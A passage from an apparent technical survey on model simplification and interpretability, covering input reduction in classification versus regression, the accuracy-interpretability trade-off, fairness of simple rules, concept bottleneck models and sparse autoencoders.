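1. An estimate on the wrong side of 50% must miss the true probability by at least the distance between the true probability and 50%. For the borrower, that distance is 0.4.
2. The wrong label raises the chance of a mistake by twice that distance. Predicting "defaults" for this borrower would raise it from 10% to 90%, or by 0.8.
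3. The extra error is therefore at most twice the miss in each case, and on average at most twice the average miss.

Nowak writes that "classification is easier than regression." If a model's probabilities are off by 0.05 on average, its accuracy is at most 10 percentage points below that of the best possible classifier, and the gap can be much smaller. For the borrower whose probability fell from 0.9 to 0.6, the upper limit on the extra error is 0.6, but the actual extra error was zero.

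The borrower example leaves out an important effect of removing an input. The model can no longer tell apart cases that differ only in that input, so the best it can do is predict their average probability. Suppose half of the borrowers repay with a probability of 0.9 and the other half with a probability of 0.6. Without the input that distinguishes them, the model gives everyone 0.75 and still predicts that they all repay, so accuracy remains 75%. If the second half's probability is 0.3 instead, everyone gets 0.6. The full model would predict that the second half default and be right 80% of the time, but the reduced model still predicts that everyone repays and is right only 60% of the time.

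Removing an input therefore doesn't reduce a well-fitted classifier's accuracy if the input never changes the predicted label, but it may reduce accuracy a lot if the input often does.

### The same outcome scored both ways

A fairer comparison would use a single outcome for both tasks, such as an apartment's price and whether that price is above the median. If the predicted and actual prices follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of *r*, the R squared of the best linear prediction is *r*², and its accuracy at picking the apartments above the median is

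½ + arcsin(*r*)/π

Suppose removing some inputs lowers R squared from 0.50 to 0.25.

| Score | All inputs | Fewer inputs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| R squared | 0.50 | 0.25 | loses half its value |
| Accuracy | 75% | 67% | loses a third of its lead over guessing |
| RMSE, in standard deviations of price | 0.71 | 0.87 | rises by 22% |
| Share of wrong labels | 25% | 33% | rises by 33% |

The first two rows suggest that reducing inputs hurts regression more, while the last two suggest that it hurts classification more. The model lost the same information in both cases, so the answer depends on the choice of scores. A claim that reduction helps one task more than the other means little without a common scale.

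### Steadier estimates and irrelevant inputs

The argument so far is that reducing inputs might do less harm in classification. In *On Bias, Variance, 0/1—Loss, and the Curse-of-Dimensionality*, Friedman (1997) gives a reason why it might also do more good. A model's estimate for any one case varies with the training data. Bias is the error in the average estimate over many training sets, and variance measures how widely individual estimates scatter around that average. In squared error, the square of the bias and the variance add up. In classification, the extra error is the penalty for a wrong label multiplied by the chance that the estimate falls on the wrong side of the threshold.

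Take the borrower with a true probability of 0.9, and suppose the estimates average 0.6 and follow a normal distribution.

| Standard deviation of the estimates | Squared error of the probability | Chance of the wrong label | Extra classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 16% | 12.7 points |
| 0.05 | 0.093 | 2% | 1.8 points |

Halving the scatter lowers the squared error by less than a tenth but removes most of the extra classification error. Reducing inputs often makes estimates vary less but adds some bias, so this result is a good reason to expect reduction to suit classification. Less scatter helps only if the average estimate is on the correct side of 0.5. If the estimates averaged 0.4 instead, halving the scatter would raise the chance of a wrong label from 84% to 98%.

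Friedman also ran simulations with nearest neighbors, a method that predicts the average outcome of the most similar past cases. Only one input determined the class. With 12,800 training cases, going from 2 inputs to 20 multiplied the squared error by 36 but the classification error by only 6. Irrelevant inputs mostly pull this method's estimates toward the overall average, which can leave the predicted label unchanged.

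This result is evidence against the rule when read in the other direction. Removing 18 irrelevant inputs would cut the squared error by 97% and the classification error by 83%, so the measure that resembles regression would improve more. The tolerance that protects a classifier from losing useful inputs also leaves it less to gain from removing irrelevant ones.

The tolerance also depends on how balanced the classes are. When they are equally common, the overall average is 0.5, so estimates that shrink toward it stay on the correct side of the threshold. But if one class is three times as common, the average is 0.75, and shrinkage can push estimates for members of the rarer class over the threshold. The table shows the effect on Friedman's classification error with 20 inputs.

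| Training cases | Equal classes | One class three times as common | The same, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16.5% | 19.5% | 15.4% |
| 1,600 | 3.9% | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| 12,800 | 1.3% | 10.5% | 1.6% |

The correction subtracts 0.25 from every estimated probability, which moves the average back to the threshold. Friedman could choose that number because he knew the true probabilities. In a second example the best correction was much smaller, and subtracting 0.25 was worse than doing nothing. Friedman warns that these examples are simple and may not resemble many real problems.

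### When the probability itself matters

Many users of a classifier need accurate probabilities as well as the most likely label. Suppose an unpaid loan costs a lender four times as much as turning away someone who would have repaid. The lender should then approve only borrowers whose chance of repaying is at least 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. In the group with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, a lender using the full model approves the first half. The reduced model gives everyone 0.75, so a lender using it rejects them all, including the half worth approving. At a threshold of 50%, the lender would approve everyone with either model, so removing the input would make no difference.

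The reduced model also can't rank people within the group, because it gives them all the same score. A lender with enough money for only half of the group couldn't use it to pick the safer half. AUC reflects this loss even when accuracy does not change.

A hospital that tells patients their risk needs accurate probabilities, so squared error is a suitable score for its model. The Brier score, a common measure for classifiers, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. Scoring a classifier this way makes classification a regression problem, so errors in the predicted probability affect the score even when they don't change the predicted class.

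### How many merged inputs a classifier needs

A different argument for reduction in classification comes from linear discriminant analysis, a classic supervised method. It assumes that the inputs follow a normal distribution within each class, with the same variances and correlations in every class, so that only the averages differ. The logarithm of the odds between two classes is then a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. This sum contains all the information in the inputs about which of the two classes is correct. With *K* classes, *K* − 1 sums are enough, because we can compare every other class with a single reference class. The ten handwritten digits would need nine sums, however many pixels the images have.

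Ordinary linear regression can manage with one merged input, just as two-class discriminant analysis can, so this is not an advantage specific to classification. If an outcome is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, that sum contains all the information the inputs carry about the outcome. In both methods, the weights have to be estimated from data that include the outcome, which is as hard as fitting a model on all the original inputs.

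PCA has no such guarantee, because it doesn't use the outcome. Merritt and Christensen deliberately tested only methods that don't use the outcome, so the *K* − 1 result cannot explain their findings.

### Single questions against broad traits

To explain the difference, Merritt and Christensen suggest that the variation unique to each input may be noise that makes classification harder but useful information in regression. They cite research on personality questionnaires, in which answers to single questions often predict life outcomes better than scores on broad traits such as extraversion. A trait score is a merged input that combines the answers to several questions.

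In *Successful explanations start with accurate descriptions* (2018), Anne Seeboth and René Mõttus predicted 40 outcomes for 8,719 British adults, using either five personality trait scores or the 50 questions behind those scores. They tested both kinds of model on people who were not in the training data. The models based on questions explained about 30% more variance on average. Mõttus and colleagues found a larger gap for ten outcomes in *Leveraging a more nuanced view of personality* (2018). The median share of variance explained was 4.2% for broad traits, 5.9% for narrower sub-traits and 9.7% for single questions.

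These relative gains are substantial, and they show that merging inputs can reduce accuracy even when the merged inputs have clear names and decades of research behind them. The large sample probably contributed to the gains. By the formula from the earlier section on accuracy, fitting 45 extra coefficients to data from 4,000 people adds error equal to only about 1% of the noise variance, and the penalty that Seeboth and Mõttus used would reduce that further.

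The studies compare individual questions with trait scores, though, not regression with classification. If a question about overeating predicts body weight better than a general self-discipline score does, it should also help predict who weighs more than 100 kilograms. Whether the part of an answer not captured by the trait score is noise or information depends mainly on the outcome, not on whether the model predicts it as a number or a category.

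### A stable ranking only in regression

A much larger benchmark by Billa and colleagues also found a difference between the two tasks, but not the same one. They tested nine interpretable methods on 137 regression datasets and seven on 79 classification datasets. Their total of sixteen methods counts four twice, because those four were used for both tasks. They scored regression by R squared and classification by the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the positive cases and raises few false alarms.

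In regression, the methods fell into three tiers. The explainable boosting machine, which adds up one curve per input and sometimes a few interactions between pairs, ranked first. The second tier contained a neural additive model, a lasso on squares and products of the inputs, and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. Plain linear models, nearest neighbors and decision trees ranked last. In classification, the explainable boosting machine ranked slightly ahead and naive Bayes did badly, but the other methods' results overlapped too much to rank them.

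Billa and colleagues then tried to predict from a dataset's properties how well the methods performed on it. They accounted for 64% of the variation in performance between datasets in regression and 28% in classification. In regression, the number of inputs was a minor factor. It mattered more whether a single input correlated strongly with the outcome, whether the relationship was linear, and whether similar cases had similar outcomes.

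The threshold argument could partly explain why classifiers are hard to rank, since models with quite different probabilities can produce the same labels. But Billa and colleagues still found no clear structure when they replaced F1 with the Brier score, so it is probably not the whole explanation. The choice of methods may also contribute. The regression group included three closely related linear models that cannot fit curves, which makes a bottom tier likely, while the classification group had only one such model.

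None of this measures the effect of removing inputs, because the benchmark ranks different methods rather than comparing the same method with more and fewer inputs. Its closest comparison is between the lasso and ordinary linear regression. The lasso used fewer terms, and its accuracy was not significantly different. This is evidence against the idea that removing inputs generally makes regression less accurate, although both methods were in the bottom tier. The benchmark has no matching result for classification, because Billa and colleagues fitted logistic regression either with a penalty on squared coefficients or with no penalty, and neither version removes inputs by setting their coefficients to zero.

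Symbolic regression software, which first selects between 2 and 12 inputs and then builds a formula from them, provides some further evidence. Although it used few inputs, its R squared did not differ significantly from that of the explainable boosting machine, and it performed well on datasets with many inputs. It performed worse on datasets with many cases, and tripling its computing time made almost no difference. Billa and colleagues attribute this weaker performance to a penalty on long formulas, which kept the formulas short even when there were enough data to support longer ones.

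## Must an interpretable model be less accurate?

In the benchmark by Billa and colleagues, short formulas predicted numbers about as well as explainable boosting machines. Both methods are interpretable, so the result doesn't show whether a black-box model would have been more accurate. Researchers have argued for more than 20 years about whether interpretable models must be less accurate, partly because they disagree about which models count as interpretable.

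### Three positions

Leo Breiman, who invented random forests, wrote in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) that accuracy and simplicity conflict in prediction. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. Many later papers draw this trade-off as a line, with linear models at one end and neural networks at the other.

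Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls the general trade-off between interpretability and accuracy a myth. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argued that simple and complex classifiers often perform about equally well when the data are structured and the inputs are meaningful. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey she co-wrote, makes the same claim for tabular data and advises developers to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions wherever possible, instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites older support for this view, David Hand's finding that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets.

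In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Andrew Bell and colleagues challenged an assumption that both camps share, that some types of model are easier to understand than others. They found that this assumption can fail when people use the models.

### Additive models against black boxes

The generalized additive model is the main interpretable alternative to black boxes on tabular data. To estimate disease risk, for example, it takes one score from a curve for blood pressure and another from a curve for body mass index, then adds them. A doctor can inspect each curve separately.

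Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned every model extensively, which took 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. This conclusion rules out the claim that only black boxes can be highly accurate, but black boxes could still be more accurate on average.

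TabArena, a public leaderboard, is better suited to measuring that average. To build it, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks. TabArena uses Elo ratings, as SelectArena does, and fixes the rating of an untuned random forest at 1000.

Elo counts wins regardless of their margin. A second measure, improvability, is the average percentage, over all datasets, by which the best method's error on a dataset is lower than the given method's. The error is 1 minus the AUC for classification with two classes, a penalty on wrong probabilities for classification with more than two, and RMSE for regression.

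The table shows the standings in November 2026, as reprinted in *TabAbax* (2026), a report on a competing model. "Tuned" means the developers also averaged several tuned versions of the model. The win rates follow from the Elo ratings.

| Method | Elo | Expected wins against the tuned explainable boosting machine | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 1957 | 98% | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1859 | 97% | 7.6% |
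| LightGBM, tuned | 1410 | 71% | 17.1% |
| Explainable boosting machine, tuned | 1254 | – | 20.6% |
| Explainable boosting machine, default settings | 1191 | 41% | 22.2% |
| LightGBM, default settings | 1184 | 40% | 21.3% |
| Linear model, tuned | 988 | 18% | 33.8% |

With default settings, the explainable boosting machine and LightGBM are about equally accurate, so a developer who tried both without tuning would often see no trade-off. Tuning helps LightGBM more, and it is then more accurate about seven times out of ten.

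The gap to the best models is much larger, and it has grown. In 2025, Erickson and colleagues rated the tuned explainable boosting machine at 1292 and the leader, a neural network, at 1569, which implies that the interpretable model would win about 17% of the time. Its expected win rate against the current leader is about 2%. Its improvability rose from 14.4% to 20.6% over the same period. The gap grew because tabular foundation models raised the top scores, not because the explainable boosting machine got worse. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report by the developers of one family of these models, says that tabular foundation models have displaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on small and medium-sized benchmarks.

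An improvability of 20.6% can be important or trivial, depending on the model's AUC. If an explainable boosting machine has an AUC of 0.85, reducing its error by 20.6% would raise its AUC to 0.88, which a lender would want. If its AUC is already 0.990, the same reduction would raise it only to 0.992. The average includes both kinds of case. Improvability also compares each method with the best other method on each dataset, so it tends to rise as more methods are added.

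The choice of datasets may also favor the leaders. *Beyond IID* (2026) warns that standard benchmarks mostly cover tasks on which tabular foundation models already excel, and introduces the more varied BeyondArena. On BeyondArena's 98 classification datasets, *TabAbax* puts Kumo-Tabular 262 points ahead of tuned LightGBM, compared with 547 on TabArena. The smaller lead still corresponds to an expected win rate of 82%. The BeyondArena results do not include explainable boosting machines.

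Rudin's claim that most methods perform similarly on tabular data was therefore easier to defend in 2021 than it is now, though it still holds for many individual datasets. Even in the 2025 results, which covered 16 kinds of model, an explainable boosting machine was the most accurate on two of the 51 datasets.

### Where additive models fall short

An additive model cannot represent an effect that depends on two inputs together. In the earlier example of a lamp that is lit when exactly one of two switches is on, the curve for each switch would be flat and the model would learn nothing. Explainable boosting machines add terms for selected pairs of inputs, which a reader can view as colored maps, but they still cannot represent effects that depend on three or more inputs at once. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models lose accuracy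 on datasets dominated by such interactions, but describes them as competitive on other tables, particularly small ones.

Koike (2026), in *BAM*, gives two contrasting cases. On health data from 70,692 people, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.825 for predicting diabetes, and an explainable boosting machine with pairs had 0.831. On hourly bicycle rentals, the errors were far apart:

| Model of bicycle rentals | RMSE |
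|---|---|
| Linear regression | 141.9 |
| Explainable boosting machine, single inputs only | 99.8 |
| BAM, 15 simple pair terms | 66.0 |
| Decision tree | 58.6 |
| Explainable boosting machine with pairs | 49.4 |

Pairs probably matter here because the effect of the hour depends on the kind of day. Rentals peak at 8 a.m. on working days but not on Sundays.

Koike also argues that explainable boosting machines are less readable than their reputation suggests. Their curves and maps often have jagged edges and sudden jumps, which are hard for a domain expert to check against existing knowledge. BAM restricts every pair term to a single smooth hill or valley. On the rental data, this restriction raised the error by a third compared with the explainable boosting machine with pair terms. There can thus be a trade-off between readability and accuracy even among models that count as interpretable.

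### Counting parameters, ranking models and asking people

In *Balancing Predictive Performance and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, Obster, Ciolacu and Humpe (2024) place interpretability on a scale, rather than treating it as a yes-or-no property of a model type, as the comparisons above do. They predicted daily bicycle traffic in four cities from the weather, public holidays, lockdowns and the opening of temporary bike lanes. For each type of model, they fitted one version with few parameters, one with many, and one tuned by cross-validation.

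Their scale sorts models first by type, using rankings from earlier papers, and then by number of parameters within each type. Among the types they class as interpretable, harder-to-read models tended to predict better, with a rank correlation of 0.36 between position on the scale and R squared. Among black boxes the correlation was −0.05. When they counted only tuned models, the correlations were 0.38 for interpretable types and 0.20 for black boxes.

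Obster and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability among interpretable models but not among black boxes. They attribute this to the different effects of extra parameters. More coefficients can let a linear model fit patterns it previously missed, whereas more trees in a random forest mostly average out noise. The effect among interpretable models was small, about 0.004 in R squared for each step on the scale.

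The scale is also questionable because it ranks models by type first, so a linear model with a thousand coefficients counts as more interpretable than any model of a lower-ranked type, however small. Lipton rejected this kind of ordering. When Obster and colleagues ranked models by number of parameters alone, larger models predicted somewhat better in both groups, so the finding that black boxes have no trade-off depends on the scale.

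In *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!* (2023), Lukas-Valentin Herm and colleagues asked people to rate five common types of model, using two datasets. The trade-off between accuracy and explainability was much less gradual than the smooth curve shown in textbooks, and it varied with the complexity of the data. In a second experiment, adding explanations made complex models seem more understandable, but the effect depended heavily on the type of explanation.

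Ratings measure how well people think they understand a model. In two public-policy settings, Bell and colleagues also tested whether people could do things such as anticipate a model's output or name its most important input. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and interpretable models were not clearly easier to understand than black boxes. They suggest that supposedly interpretable models have weaknesses of their own, and that more information about a model can confuse people. The second explanation fits the apartment experiments, in which people who saw all the coefficients of an eight-input model were worst at guessing its predictions.

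The choice of measure can therefore decide whether a trade-off appears. Parameter counts tend to produce one, since a model with more parameters can usually fit more patterns. Expert rankings produce one if the experts already believe complex models are hard to read. User tests are the most relevant to someone who has to work with a model, but their results apply to particular people and tasks. A lender's staff may find a black box with a good explanation as usable as a formula, but an auditor who needs to know how it treats every possible applicant may not.

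### Why an accurate simple model might exist

Mathematically, the best model from a restricted set can't fit the training data better than the best model from a larger set that includes that set. It may still predict new data more accurately, as we saw with removed inputs.

The restriction might also not reduce accuracy at all. In his 2001 paper, Breiman asserted the trade-off but also described a reason to doubt it. There are 142,506 ways to choose five inputs from 30, and many of the resulting regressions may have errors within 1% of the lowest. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set contains every model whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best.

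Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr developed this into an argument for simple models in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022). If very many models are nearly as accurate as the best one, at least one of them is likely to be simple. Suppose that of a million possible models, 1,000 are nearly as accurate as the best (the Rashomon set) and 5,000 are simple. If the simple models are scattered at random, we should expect five of them to be in the Rashomon set, and the chance of finding none there is below 1%.

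The weak point is the assumption of random scatter. For the lamp with two switches, every accurate model has to combine the switches, so none of them is additive, however many there are. Semenova and colleagues therefore suggest training several different kinds of model as a practical check. If they all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and a search for a simple model is worthwhile. The models mentioned here perform about equally well on the diabetes data, but not on the bicycle rentals.

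Noise helps explain why the Rashomon set is often large. Suppose a complex classifier is right 95% of the time and a simple one 90%. If we flip 30% of the labels at random, the complex model is right 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 68% of the time and the simple one 66%. The gap falls from five points to two, so a Rashomon set with a margin of three points now includes the simple model.

Noise also makes complex models harder to fit. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts with Noise* (2023), Semenova, Rudin and co-authors argue that developers who validate their models on noisy data choose simpler kinds of model, and that a larger share of these simpler models is nearly as good as the best. This would explain why simple models do well in areas such as criminal justice and lending, where much of what determines the outcome isn't in the data.

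This is only a modest defense of simple models, because in the flipped-label example the complex model lost more of its accuracy than the simple one, which did not itself improve. The same effect may explain the success of the two-input model of reoffending.

Even where an accurate simple model exists, finding it can take a lot of computing time. Billa and colleagues report that methods which explicitly search for small models took significantly longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax."

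### The price of interpretability

In *The Price of Interpretability*, Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019) define that price as the accuracy a developer gives up to reach a given level of interpretability. They assume people take in a model one step at a time, such as one coefficient of a formula or one split of a tree. Under this assumption, a model is easier to understand if it takes few steps and the unfinished model predicts well after each one.

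Their example predicts a child's age from height and weight, both standardized, with a correlation of 0.9. Predicting the average age for everyone gives a mean squared error of 2.04. The best formula is

age = 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight

measured from the average age, with an error of 0.25. The table shows several ways to build up a formula. The last column adds up the errors along the way, and a lower total counts as more interpretable.

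| Steps | Error after step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.27 × height | 0.42 | – | – | 0.4 |
| 1.27 × height, then −0.18 × weight | 0.42 | 0.39 | – | 0.8 |
| 2.12 × height, then −0.94 × weight | 1.13 | 0.25 | – | 1.4 |
| −0.94 × weight, then 2.12 × height | 4.74 | 0.25 | – | 5.0 |
| 1.70 × height, then −0.94 × weight, then change 1.70 to 2.12 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 1.3 |

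Height alone accounts for 80% of the variation in age and the full formula for 88%, so dropping weight loses eight percentage points. But the reader then doesn't have to interpret a negative coefficient on weight. Heavier children are older on average, and the coefficient is negative only because it compares children of the same height. A reader who hears about weight first starts with a formula that predicts age less accurately than guessing the average.

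Each step in the second row is the best one available at that point. The row starts better than the third but finishes worse, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one over the other. Bertsimas and colleagues express the preference as a number, γ (gamma), and multiply the error after step *k* by γ to the power *k*. The table uses γ = 1, under which the three-step route to the best formula scores slightly better than the two-step route from height to weight. With γ = 10, the three-step route scores 299 and the two-step route 36, where lower is better. As γ grows, the measure becomes a count of steps, which for a linear model is the number of inputs it uses.

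This shows why it is hard to give a single figure for how much accuracy a model loses by being interpretable. Each formula's accuracy is fixed, but a developer has to choose γ before saying which formula is more interpretable, and the right value depends on how people read.

### When a simpler rule is also less fair

People often accept a less accurate model because they expect a simple rule to be fairer, or at least easier to check for bias. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that simplification has a cost in fairness too. They consider a college or an employer that ranks applicants and admits those at the top. Their proof makes four main assumptions:

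- An applicant's true productivity depends on their inputs and not on which of two groups they belong to.
- One group is disadvantaged, meaning that the better a combination of inputs is, the fewer of its holders come from that group relative to the other.
- Different combinations of inputs have different true productivity, so no input is useless.
- A simple rule places applicants in cells that fix some inputs and ignore the rest, and it gives everyone in a cell the cell's average productivity.

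Dropping inputs is one of the two ways of building a simple rule that they name, and a decision tree is the other.

These numbers fit their worked example, apart from a tiny adjustment needed in the proof to avoid ties. There are 1,000 applicants and two yes-or-no qualifications. Applicants with both are productive, and the others are hardly productive.

| Qualifications | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group |
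|---|---|---|
| Both | 360 | 10 |
| First only | 90 | 40 |
| Second only | 40 | 90 |
| Neither | 10 | 360 |

Suppose the employer drops the second qualification. The 500 applicants with the first one now look identical. If the employer admits 100 of them at random, about 74 will be productive and 10 will come from the disadvantaged group.

A better rule first admits the ten disadvantaged applicants who have both qualifications, and then picks at random from the other 490. Of the first 100 people admitted, about 76 are now productive and 17 come from the disadvantaged group. If the employer admits all 500, the two rules give the same result. The new rule never admits fewer productive people or fewer disadvantaged people than the old one, and it sometimes admits more of both. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that, under their assumptions, every simple rule can be improved in this way.

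Their second result is that dropping an input can create an incentive to discriminate. When the employer knows both qualifications, group membership adds no information. When the employer knows only the first, 80% of the advantaged applicants who have it are productive, compared with 20% of the disadvantaged ones. An employer who cares only about productivity then has a reason to use group membership against the disadvantaged group. Hiding information can have this effect in practice. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a field experiment by Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr on laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records, which found that racial gaps in callbacks grew after the laws took effect.

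The theorem does not imply that restoring the dropped input makes the rule fairer. If the employer uses both qualifications and admits the best 370 applicants, all of them are productive, but only 10 (3%) come from the disadvantaged group, compared with 10% under the simple rule. The rule that improves both productivity and fairness has to treat the two groups differently, which may be illegal if the groups are defined by race or sex.

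A more general version of the proof covers any rule that ignores group membership and gives the same score to people with different true productivity, so the result also applies when merging inputs loses information. But the theorem assumes that the decision-maker knows the true averages. With few training cases, removing a weak input can make predictions more accurate, and the theorem does not include that gain. It is most relevant where data are plentiful and the dropped input is informative, as an admissions essay might be for a college with decades of records.

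### Model types and numbers of inputs

Comparing types of model is little help in estimating how removing inputs affects accuracy, because the inputs stay the same. TabArena, for example, gives every model the same columns and varies how the model combines them. On the bicycle rentals, the error fell from 141.9 to 49.4 without any change in the available inputs, so we can't use that difference to predict what would happen if someone deleted the temperature.

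The theoretical arguments apply better to reducing inputs, because dropping an input also restricts the model. The models in Breiman's example of a Rashomon set each used a different choice of five inputs, and a large Rashomon set makes it more likely that a model with few inputs will be accurate enough.

The two kinds of simplification can also substitute for each other. People can plot any two-input model in full, as with the yacht data, so a developer who needs only two inputs can keep an accurate black box. An additive model can instead keep hundreds of weak inputs when dropping them would reduce accuracy, but a reader then has hundreds of curves to inspect.

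## What changes when the inputs are pixels, words or a network's activations?

An additive model with hundreds of curves takes a long time to read, but each curve shows the effect of one input, such as blood pressure, that means the same thing for every patient. A color photograph of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 inputs, and none of them has a fixed meaning. The same pixel may show a wing in one photograph and sky in the next. A formula that used only five pixels would be short, but a reader would learn nothing about birds from it.

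Words are easier to interpret than pixels. It's easy to see why the word "prize" might help a spam filter, for example. But a language model turns each token (a word or part of one) into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list at every layer. In Gemma-2 2B, a small model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. A single activation can be as hard to interpret as a pixel. Anthropic (2023) cites a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

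Dropping inputs therefore helps little, because the ones that remain are no easier to name. Some researchers instead merge the inputs into a few named concepts, while others rewrite them as a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero.

### From an image to named concepts to a label

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older idea for making image classifiers readable:

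1. People label the training images with concepts, such as wing color and beak shape, as well as with the final answer, such as the species.
2. A neural network learns to turn an image into one score per concept.
3. A second model predicts the answer from those scores alone.

A radiologist who sees that the network has scored a smudge as a bone spur can correct the score and get a new prediction. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy rose well above that of a standard network.

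"Concept Bottleneck Models" tests the method on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts, and on 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten concepts. The first model predicts the concepts from the image, and the second predicts the answer from the concepts. The paper compares three ways of training them. In independent training, the second model learns from people's concept labels, and in sequential training it learns from the first model's scores. Joint training fits both models at once by minimizing the answer error plus λ times the concept errors.

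| Training | Wrong species | RMSE of arthritis grade |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Standard network without concepts | 17.5% | 0.441 |

Using the concepts lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points on birds but did not lower it on X-rays. This is the opposite of the rule that merging suits classification better than regression, although two datasets aren't enough to show which is right. The X-ray task was also unusually well suited to concepts, because radiologists use these same ten to assign the grade, and few fields have such a list.

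A concept, such as "black wing", is a merged input that is named before it is calculated. Merged inputs of this kind are the most likely to be readable. But computing the concept still uses every pixel, and the network that computes it remains a black box, so the reader can follow only the step from concepts to answer.

### How a concept score can carry extra information

Suppose crows and ravens both have black wings. A yes or no on that concept can't tell them apart, but the network produces a score between 0 and 1, and joint training rewards any score that helps to identify the species. The network could give crows 0.92 and ravens 0.98, and the second model could then separate them at 0.95. Both scores look like "yes" to a reader, but they also carry information about the species, which researchers call leakage.

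λ affects how much leakage to expect. In the joint bird model λ was 0.01, so an error in one concept counted a hundredth as much as an error in the species. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used the same value and reports that the results depend heavily on it. Checking the concepts as yes-or-no answers would not reveal the leakage. Joint training had the lowest concept error of the three methods, at 3.1%, even though it gives the network the most freedom to distort the scores.

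The concept labels can also make it hard to tell what the network has learned. People's labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same labels. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labeled as having them, even one whose wings were out of view. A network could therefore predict the concepts correctly by first recognizing the species.

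*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) checked concept bottleneck models against species-level labels and labels for individual photographs. A model trained on the species-level labels matched 94.6% of them, but only 81.1% of the photograph labels. The two sets of labels are substantially consistent, according to the audit, and some of the gap must come from noise. Still, the 94.6% figure overstates how well the model describes the bird in a particular photograph.

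### Few concepts, many of them wrong

Newer models often avoid hand-labeled concepts by using a vision-language model, which measures how well an image matches a phrase such as "black wing". Developers can then use thousands of concepts, too many for anyone to read, so they usually restrict the model to a few for each image.

Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, tested whether the concepts that stay on are correct, using 312 bird attributes that people had labeled in each photograph. Some of their models got concept scores from a predictor trained on those labels, and others from CLIP, a vision-language model. CLIP recognized the attributes poorly, with an AUC of 0.565 compared with 0.859 for the trained predictor. The table shows three of the resulting models.

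| Source of concept scores | Active concepts per photograph | Active concepts that are correct | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained predictor | 11 | 54% | 77.5% |
| CLIP, few concepts | 14 | 18% | 76.4% |
| CLIP, more concepts | 51 | 15% | 83.2% |

The first two models are about equally accurate and brief, but most of the concepts in the second are wrong. In two photographs that Panousis and Marcos show, people marked 28 and 30 of the 312 attributes as present, so concepts picked at random would be right about 9% of the time.

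A model can identify species from wrong concepts because the image determines which concepts are active. If "red bill" and "striped back" are always active together for one species, the second model can use the pair as a code for that species, even if the bird has neither. Inputs with plain names, like the understandable ones Rossberg and colleagues selected, don't help a reader if the names are false.

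Accuracy over all 312 yes-or-no answers, a common score, doesn't reveal the problem because most attributes are absent from any one bird. The first two models scored 90.2% and 87.1%, but a model that marked every concept as absent would also score about 90%.

Better concepts came with lower accuracy. The first model in the table had the best balance of brevity, correct concepts and accuracy, but was 5.7 points less accurate than the third. On photographs of scenes, the corresponding loss was 8.7 points, yet only 35% of the active concepts were correct. When fewer concepts were active, they tended to be more correct, but not enough to make the explanations reliable.

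Panousis and Marcos also showed 50 people the active concepts for 30 images each and asked whether the model had classified each image correctly. People's trust in a model rose with the share of correct concepts (correlation 0.94) but tended to be lower for more accurate models. They could judge only by the concepts, so they thought a correct classification was wrong when the concepts didn't explain it.

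### Making the list longer

A sparse autoencoder does the opposite of a concept bottleneck. It is a small network that rewrites a list of activations, *x*, as a much longer list, *h*, and then tries to rebuild *x* from it. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, give the standard version:

*h* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

*x̂* = *W*_d*h* + *b*_d

Each entry of *h* is a weighted sum of all the activations plus a constant, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. The rebuilt list *x̂* is another set of weighted sums. Training picks the weights and constants that minimize

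‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (|*h*₁| + |*h*₂| + … + |*h*_D|)

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt list. The second is the lasso's penalty, applied to the entries of *h* instead of to coefficients, so different entries can be zero for different tokens. The weights that rebuild *x* from each entry have a fixed overall size. Otherwise, training could shrink the penalty to almost nothing by making every entry tiny and those weights huge.

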